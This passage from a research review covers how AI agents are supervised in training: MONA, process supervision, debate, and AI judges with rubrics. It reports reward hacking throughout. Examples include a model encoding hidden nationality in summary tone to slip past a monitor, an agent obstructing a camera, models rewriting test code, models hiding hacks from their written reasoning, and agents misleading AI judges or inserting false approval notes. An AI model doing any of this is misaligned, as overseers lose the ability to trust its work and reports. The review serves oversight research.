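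In another task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while checking whether income exceeded expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by \$355 a year, and a critical one for an otherwise identical English teacher. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model could without that information.

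This experiment shows that a model can learn to pass hidden messages to itself, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused the secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

In the last task, an agent on a grid was meant to push one of two blocks into a hole. It earned 1 point for each block that fell in and lost 0.01 for each move, and the episode ended when a camera detected a block falling in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed in both, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well, but it still succeeded without obstructing the camera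 over a range of planning lengths.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when it does. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The hidden messages returned, because the agent learned to sway the frozen copy with its tone. Chemists using MONA in the battery project would therefore have to score step 201 when it happens, and could not raise the score after the battery passed.

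All three experiments were small and designed to invite cheating. The two with language models lasted only two steps, so they reveal little about how MONA would work over 500 steps. The method also makes no difference when the whole task is a single step, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, where the model received nothing from outside until its answer was complete.

### Cheating within a single step

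MONA makes each step's score no harder to game. In the programming task, for instance, the model could still write a program that recognised the tests and printed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are often easier to detect than schemes that span several steps, if each step is small enough for the overseer to judge.

Dividing a reward into smaller parts does not necessarily reduce cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by rewriting the function that ran the tests. The paper compares rewarding the model only for passing every test with giving partial credit for each test passed. Cheating became dominant slightly later with partial credit, but the delay was not statistically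 significant. By the end of training, the difference in cheating was negligible.

Partial credit slightly delays learning to cheat because the training algorithm, like DeepSeek's, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Suppose one of 16 attempts cheats and scores 1. If the other 15 score zero because each fails at least one test, the cheat is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If partial credit gives five of them 0, five 0.4 and five 0.8, the cheat is only 1.6 above. The agent then learns the cheat more slowly, but the cheat still scores highest.

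Partial credit is a weak form of process supervision because the tests score only the finished program. A person reading the code might notice the rewritten function. Still, the result shows that a denser reward is no safer when the same cheat earns every part of it.

A judge can examine every step and still miss a fault in the overall approach. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audited correct and incorrect solutions to science benchmarks for "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer while avoiding the skill that the question was meant to test. Solution hacking appeared in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. These figures are probably too low, because the automatic judge caught only 61% of the cases that human experts had identified.

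In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until their product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of using the intended number theory. Yet every step was valid, and the answer was certain to be right because a number has only one set of prime factors, so this would be a good method outside an exam.

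A model may also take a more worrying shortcut, checking a few cases correctly and then assuming that the pattern always holds. In the battery project, an agent might measure three pellets properly and conclude that a whole family of compounds is stable. A chemist who marks each measurement separately will approve all three. To catch the mistake, the chemist has to judge the whole argument, which is the harder task that scoring small steps was supposed to avoid.

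A reasoning model's steps include the thoughts it writes before it acts. Process supervision directly rewards good written reasoning, which OpenAI considered an advantage. But Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning may not reflect what the model is doing internally, so a model can learn to write better thoughts without behaving better.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training signal also covered the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the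 end.

In a comparable run where the training signal no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the first run, although that run was small. A laboratory that rewards steps would therefore do better to score the agent's actions, such as the furnace settings it chooses, and not its written reasoning, so that people can still learn from that reasoning.

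### The price of approving only what people understand

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has objected that an agent rewarded only for steps its overseer understands will be limited by that understanding. Such an agent may be safe, but it may be unable to do the work people wanted an advanced agent for.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback. Their example is the 37th move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In Go this would be a needless loss, because the rules clearly determine who won. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling action might be brilliant or might exploit an error in the reward, and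 people may be unable to tell which.

One reply to Byrnes is that work is often easier to evaluate than to produce, as Leike and colleagues assume. A chemist who would normally choose an experiment with a 40% chance of leading to a working battery may recognise one with a 60% chance when the agent suggests it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly forecasts how well the expert would do after each action, and that it finds the best possible policy if the approval correctly forecasts how well that policy would do. But the proofs require accurate forecasts, which are hardest to make for unfamiliar compounds.

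The overseer could also get help with the forecasts from a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. This would let the agent use plans that the overseer alone could not follow, but the helpers might have the wrong incentives. In the loan task, traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would see their confidence and approve the summary without knowing why they were confident.

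A compromise is to let the agent learn from the rewards of the next few steps and rely on approval for anything later. Longer planning usually makes an agent more capable, but it also gives it more room to scheme. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for agents whose schemes people can no longer detect, and for uses where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. When they wrote in early 2025, they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

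At step 340, when the agent proposes a compound that no laboratory has made, MONA removes its incentive to set up a misleading test for later. The chemists still have to decide whether the compound is worth making. The agent will stay with familiar compounds, and may never find a better one, if they approve only what they understand well, but it will learn to make proposals that sound plausible if that is enough to win approval. Uesato and colleagues concluded that process supervision can compete with outcome supervision in general only if people come to understand the work better through training, expert advice or help from AI.

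## Can AI assistance make human judges accurate enough?

A chemist who can't judge a step alone might be able to judge it with help from an AI model. Confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out usually takes less skill than finding it. A chemist might need a week to notice that a simulation ignored moisture in the air, but five minutes to confirm it after a colleague mentions it. Methods that use this difference to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems are called *scalable oversight*. In experiments with people, these methods have produced modest gains at best, and some kinds of help have led judges to repeat the model's mistakes.

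### Ways to help a judge

The simplest form of help is a critique, in which a model lists possible faults in the agent's work and a human judge checks the list. Suppose a chemist working alone notices 30% of faulty steps. A critic points out 60% of the rest, and the chemist confirms 90% of those. Together they catch $0.3+0.7\times0.6\times0.9$, or 68%, of the faulty steps. But if the critic overlooks the same faults as the chemist, the gain disappears. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT, made individual people better at reviewing code, but a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

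The chemist can also split a question into parts. "Should the robot make this compound?" becomes "Will it conduct?", "Will it survive the furnace?" and so on, and a rule combines the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this may not be enough, because the parts still require judgement and existing methods can't recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Suppose ten answers must all be favourable, and each has a 90% chance of being favourable. The chance that all ten are favourable is 35% if they are independent, but 90% if they rest on the same simulation and are either all favourable or all unfavourable. A chemist who knows how reliable each answer is still can't tell whether to approve the compound without knowing how the answers depend on one another.

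Splitting a question into smaller ones can also omit the point of the original. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which splitting helped people with factual questions but did not help them detect deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which builds up AI assistance in stages. People first train an agent on a narrow task that they can judge. That agent then helps them judge a second, more capable agent, which helps them judge a third. To train an agent that writes novels, for example, people could use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. The helpers have to cover everything that matters, because the new agent may sacrifice any quality that nobody evaluates.

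Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate from one stage to the next. Suppose each stage's error rate is 2% from new mistakes, plus the previous stage's error rate multiplied by some factor. With a factor of 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4%, but with a factor of 1.5 it grows from 2% at the first stage to 26% at the fifth.

### A debate about step 340

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems, often copies of the same model, argue for and against an answer, and a judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. In the battery project, the agent might defend its next step while a critic gets a reward for persuading the chemist to reject it.

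At step 340, the agent plans to make a new sulphur compound by heating a powder to 600°C for 12 hours. The critic objects that the compound will lose its sulphur at that temperature. The agent replies that a simulation predicts it will be stable up to 700°C. The critic accepts the simulation but points out that it assumes a sealed tube, from which sulphur vapour can't escape, whereas the robot will use an open dish. The agent insists that the tube will be sealed. The chemist checks the robot's instructions, sees that they specify an open dish and rules for the critic, so the step gets a low reward before the experiment is run.

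The chemist had no experience with this compound and didn't have to assess the simulation. The debate reduced the disagreement to a fact that anyone in the laboratory could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software, in which an argument about a large, complicated change to a program comes down to which version of a library is installed.

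Debate saves effort because it follows only one path through an argument. If a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten, there are 1,000 basic claims. At each level the critic chooses which claim to dispute, so the chemist checks just one of the 1,000. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with debaters of unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

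The method works only if the debate ends at a question the judge can decide. If the argument about the compound had come down to how it will behave after ten years, the chemist would have had nothing to look up. The critic must also find the flaw, and the chemist must recognise it.

### Assisted judges who repeat the model's mistakes

Shi and colleagues measured how well people supervise AI with and without help. They used eight datasets to assemble 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an assistant's message was deceptive. They recruited 416 people online, collected three judgements per question under each condition, and took the most common judgement as the human answer.

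Without help, the human answers were right 62.5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time, but often on different questions. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a method that always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

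| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Where the helping model was right | Where the helping model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Task split into parts by Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people became much worse at catching the model's mistakes, which is a supervisor's job. Even a perfect selector choosing among Sonnet's three answers would have scored only about 72%, down from 78%. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one kind of help and to 84.9% with the other.

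One comparison was between two almost identical replies about music and hormones, one of which ended with a question about a film the user had watched. The user had preferred that reply, and so did all three people who judged without AI help. Both models described the film question as out of place, and all six people who had help chose the other reply. No one judging the replies saw the earlier conversation, which might have explained the question.

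Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its other two was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which reply a user preferred. Splitting the task into parts didn't make people think independently either. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

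These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also chose questions that both people and models often get wrong, and tested each kind of help with only one model. Still, the drop of about 15 percentage points is large and appeared with both kinds of help.

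On questions about when law or medicine should treat groups of people differently, however, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI help more sensibly when they saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. For the battery project, this suggests showing chemists the measurements and simulation settings relevant to a step before they see whether the model recommends it.

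The perfect selector remains hypothetical, because nobody knows in advance whether the person or the model is right. The researchers tried to choose between them using signals such as each side's confidence, across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and answer source. Even the best selection rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points worse than always trusting the more accurate of the two.

### Debates before human judges

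Debate might avoid this problem, because one of the debaters has a reason to attack the wrong answer. An early experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. When people debated, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When AI models argued instead, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with one adviser, a difference too small to be meaningful. The models quoted less useful evidence than people did and repeated themselves.

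Newer models argue better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 non-experts judge debates by Claude Opus 4.5 about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Each side of the debate had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the people started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

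Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single model, which argued for the right statement in some sessions and the wrong one in others, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When the researchers combined the judgements of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was informative, since 75% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence were correct, but only 28% of judgements reached that level.

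The rise in accuracy from below 50% to above it matters because a reward model fitted to judges who are usually wrong learns to score the false statement above the true one. But half the gain only brought the judges up to chance. The percentages are based on 92 people, too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than chance. The single-adviser group also started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve.

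Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The topics in their study were obscure to the judges, but the debaters probably knew the facts from their training. If a question is about a compound that no laboratory has made, the debaters may not know the answer either. The study's questions also required little multi-step reasoning, while most of the battery project requires a lot of it.

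Judges can also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used a manipulative technique: unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to influence how people read the rest. The side using the technique accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

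The techniques shifted judgements towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four seemed to have this effect, but the study was too small to confirm it for any one of them. Only 30% of participants identified the manipulative side. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so warning judges about such tactics might help.

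Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is weaker evidence than the effect of the techniques, though it looks more alarming, because there were only four stories and the speaking order was fixed within each. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

The researchers told the models to use these techniques and kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how often debaters would learn such tactics on their own. But training rewards winning, so a technique that adds 8.6 points to the chance of winning, whether the claim is true or false, will earn either debater more reward. If both adopt it, the advantage may cancel out, but the chemist will have to read longer and more confusing debates.

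Focusing on physical evidence may help judges avoid mistakes. Participants whose explanations focused on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But those participants may have been better judges to begin with, so this doesn't prove that telling people to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Even an unbiased judge can reach the wrong verdict if the critic can't find the flaw in the agent's argument. Suppose the agent claims that the new compound will not break down inside a battery, and supports this with 100 smaller claims, each ruling out one chemical reaction. One of the 100 is false, but finding out which would take months of simulation. The critic can tell that something is probably wrong, because closely related compounds all break down. But it has to dispute a particular claim, and if it picks one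 at random, it has a 1% chance of choosing the false one.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in her experiments. The chemist can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument, because a correct argument for a different compound might look the same.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate* as a remedy. The prover, here the agent, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator, here the critic, only has to give each smaller claim a probability of being true, rather than find a flaw. The prover must then pick one of the smaller claims and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

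Suppose the agent's argument needs ten claims to be true, and neither side can tell which of them are. Claims of this kind are true 70% of the time, so the critic gives each a probability of 70%. The agent might object that 70% is too low for the fourth claim, but it knows no more about that claim than the critic does, so on average such objections gain it nothing. If the ten claims are independent, the chance that all are true is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, and the agent loses. If the agent does have good evidence for a claim, it can use that evidence to challenge the critic's probability.

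The researchers proved that an honest estimator can win on average against false arguments while using computing power comparable to the prover's. In 2026, they corrected the method's central definition because of an error in the first version of the main theorem.

However, the method rejects some correct arguments that have many steps, because small doubts about each step add up. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each has a probability of 98%, the conclusion has a probability of 82%. Lowering each to 93% reduces it to 48%. To be sure of winning, an honest agent needs what the researchers call a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays about as likely when these probabilities change slightly. Several independent measurements that support the same conclusion would provide one. A laboratory is least likely to have these for a compound nobody has made, so an agent trained this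 way might, like one trained with MONA, keep to familiar materials.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that let the critic win just by showing that the agent's argument is too fragile. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the agent says 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of catching the lie. If the agent says only 50 do, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under these rules, the agent loses for relying on such a narrow majority.

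The new method's guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question rather than only on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The proof still assumes that people judge the basic claims correctly.

### The price of an assisted judgement

A dense reward requires many judgements. Each debate that Carro and colleagues used could run to 600 words, which takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At that length, a human judge would need about 21 hours to read one debate for each of the 500 steps in the battery project, and training needs many projects.

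If chemists judged debates about only 1% of the steps and left the rest to a reward model, they would spend about 12 minutes on each project. But debate would improve only the judgements that the reward model learns from, not the model's ability to extrapolate to the other 495 steps.

In theory, a judge may need to read very little of each debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can settle, the judge has to inspect only about $\log n$ bits of the transcript, where $n$ is the size of the question. For a question of a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. But the proof limits only the number of bits, and some of them might record answers that take a chemist an afternoon to check.

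Difficult questions can also require many debates. In Li and colleagues' example, one debate catches a lie about a quarter of the time. If each paper's reliability rests on another argument of the same kind, and so on for three levels, the chance falls to $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64. Catching the lie with 95% probability would then take about 190 debates. This is far less work than checking all 970,000 basic claims, but far too slow for a single step of a project. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it can only query people's judgements and has no information about how people reach them. The debaters could practise against a model of human judgement, but such a model is least reliable on unfamiliar work.

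Fewer debates could be enough in training if lies were punished heavily, as in the example of the hidden CUDA failures. If an accepted claim earns 1 point and a single debate exposes a lie 1 time in 64, a penalty of more than 63 points makes lying unprofitable. But if the judge also wrongly rejects 2% of honest claims, an honest agent would gain an average of 0.98 points per claim from acceptances and lose 1.26 from rejections, so it would do better to claim nothing. Heavy penalties work only if judges almost never reject honest claims, and the accuracies measured by Shi, Carro and their colleagues are far below that standard.

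### What laboratories use

Developers already routinely use AI critiques to check code. Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an OpenAI model reviews every change employees propose to the company's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. This shows that AI help can be fast and cheap enough for everyday work, but it doesn't show that the resulting judgements serve as a training reward.

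*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. Companies don't publish everything about their training, so some may use these methods privately. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step scoring for agents in real use.

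Human attention is already scarce at these companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and that people review about 50 of them. That is at most 0.0001% of the agents' activity, or one step in every 2,000 projects if each project has 500 steps. At OpenAI, automated monitoring sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding agents' runs for review. People do these reviews to find misconduct, not to supply rewards, but the figures indicate how little of the agents' work they have time to read.

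The closest published examples in training use AI models as judges. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training on mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that debate before a weaker AI judge reduced reward hacking on mathematics problems.

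## Can AI judges supply the reward instead?

Even at five seconds a step, a person would need almost 7,000 hours to score 10,000 simulated versions of the battery project. An AI judge (a language model that scores another model's work) can score every step, because engineers can run as many copies of it as they can pay for.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a move from judging each piece of work to supplying criteria that a model can apply repeatedly. They warn that the resulting scores are only proxies for what people want.

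### From principles to rubrics

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which an AI judge compares pairs of answers using written principles. Its choices train a reward model, as human choices would. The principles are general, so the judge must work out how they apply to each case. Rubrics are more specific and list weighted criteria for a particular task. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, an ordinary right-or-wrong check is a rubric with a single criterion.

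Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, turned a small amount of expert judgement into such a reward. Their agent rewrote search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria. An AI judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. If $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$ and $s_c$ its score, the reward from the rubric is

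$$R=\sum_c w_c\,\frac{s_c}{2}$$

In the battery project, chemists could grade 100 steps in the same way. An AI judge might then score the agent's proposal at step 340, to heat a new sulphur compound, like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests something the project still needs to know | 0.4 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Gives evidence that the compound will survive the furnace | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 |
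| Fits the remaining budget | 0.2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Gives the robot complete instructions | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| **Reward** | | | **0.95** |

Graded scores also help the agent learn from groups in which every attempt fails. With a pass-or-fail reward, it would learn nothing from these groups. Bansal and colleagues combined their rubric with an automatic measure of the search results. The combined reward distinguished between attempts in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. The trained agent also found the right documents slightly more often.

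AI models can write the rubric too. In *TRCA* (2026), a model writes criteria for each type of task before training begins. The criteria reward uncovering relevant facts and taking useful actions, and penalize actions that can't be carried out. The training program then applies the criteria to every step of a long task without consulting a judge again.

Other judges reason at length before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that these judges trained better agents than judges that score immediately, according to a stronger judge used as the standard. The reasoning judges had this advantage only if they had learned from the stronger judge's reasoning. With enough training, however, a model with only 8 billion parameters learned to write answers that misled much larger judges, including GPT-4.1.

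### Two ways for a rubric to go wrong

The evidence for the proposal at step 340 is the simulation that wrongly assumed a sealed tube. A judge that noticed this mistake would score the evidence 0, and the reward would fall from 0.95 to 0.65. The rubric also has no criterion for whether the material will last in a battery, so even a perfect judge applying it would leave that out of the score.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two faults separately. They trained a model on medical and science questions with rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the judges' decisions. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and the stronger judge on 92%. The stronger judge costs much more to run, so a lab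 that wants millions of scores may be tempted to use the weak one.

At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria on which the model had just begun to earn credit. Under the weak medical judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. In science, that share rose from 63% to 75%. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

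Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit for work that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something related in place of what the criterion asked for, as with the simulation of a sealed tube.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. When strong judges used the rubrics to compare answers from before and after training, they preferred the trained model. Strong judges without the rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

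*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. As with human judges, averaging many scores removes the noise but not the bias. An agent trained with an AI judge instead of chemists therefore learns to exploit the AI's biases instead of the chemists', and can try to do so millions of times.

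### Faults that the judge can't see either

A judge might be useful on unfamiliar work if it could recognise good answers that the agent can't yet produce. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by inserting faults into good answers to 500 difficult requests. In one answer, they removed the part of a database command that limits what it deletes. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the faults on its own and 95.6% with feedback.

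The researchers next had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions written by a smaller model. Only one revision in each pair fixed the fault. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on faults it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time on faults it had needed feedback to fix. A judge similar to the agent is therefore less reliable on the faults that the agent needs feedback to fix.

The problem looked worse in real conversations. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the revision that addressed the user's complaint in only 54% of cases for the small model and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are less certain, because the judge could declare a tie and the automatic method for deciding which revision worked often disagreed with human annotators. But users clearly had information that the judge lacked, as chemists would if they had just seen a pellet crack.

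When AI judges make mistakes, they usually accept bad work rather than reject good work. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model checked its own answers to olympiad problems. Nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong, but it rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. One exception, cited by Gupta and Joshi, is a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

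Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading models together were equivalent to about two independent votes. In another, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger.

### A note that changes the verdict

Engineers can give a judge tools to run the agent's code or look at the files the agent changed. This should make its verdicts depend more on facts and less on how convincing the agent's report sounds. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* by adding one false sentence to the judge's instructions. The sentence said that an expert had reviewed the work and found that it failed, if the judge usually passed it, or that it succeeded, if the judge usually failed it.

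In tests with four judges and five sets of tasks, the false note reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one task, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave the work 0.99. With the false note, it confirmed the same thing but gave the work 0.70 and failed it. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

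In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, so too little investigation was not the main cause. These models were also more likely to change a correct verdict after longer investigations. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not remove it, and they also made the judges ignore correct notes.

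A laboratory can keep false notes out of its own instructions, but an agent writes much of the record that the judge reads. When the researchers put such a note in the middle of that record, it still had roughly half its usual effect. An agent in training might therefore learn that it scores higher when it claims someone has approved its work. On four of the five sets of tasks, though, notes of failure influenced the judge more than notes of success.

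### What sets the pace of exploitation

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The only reward came from a judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang tested 12 combinations of agent and judge. Three of those with the smaller agent illustrate the pattern over 150 training steps:

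| Size of judge (parameters) | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The agents usually misled the judges with fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one solution, an agent correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The best judge in the table accepted a similar solution from the larger agent.

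Wang's results suggest that exploitation depends on the quality of the judge alone, rather than on how far the judge's ability exceeds the agent's. Wang compared the smaller agent under the 3-billion-parameter judge with the larger agent under the 7-billion-parameter judge. The 3-billion judge had the greater lead over its agent. If that lead determined exploitation, this judge should have taken longer to mislead, but its agent misled it 3.5 times sooner. A second planned comparison also went against the idea that the lead matters. Across all 12 combinations, better judges accepted fewer new wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69).

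Still, 12 combinations were too few to distinguish the two theories statistically. The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the agent, the case that matters most for advanced agents. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the agent they scored, and the exception solved about as many problems as its agent. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger agent improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had limited its improvement. The smaller agent showed no clear improvement even with that reward.

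### Why wrong acceptances usually do more harm

A judge can wrongly accept bad work or wrongly reject good work. If these errors are random, what matters most is the difference

$$J=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{good work})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{bad work})$$

A judge that accepts 90% of good work and 30% of bad work has $J=0.6$, so good work earns 0.6 more on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that an agent trained with such a judge still learns the right behaviour, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, the agent learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it gets worse. A judge that accepts 70% of good work and 10% of bad work also has $J=0.6$, but in the paper's experiments, wrong acceptances often did more damage than wrong rejections even when $J$ was the same.

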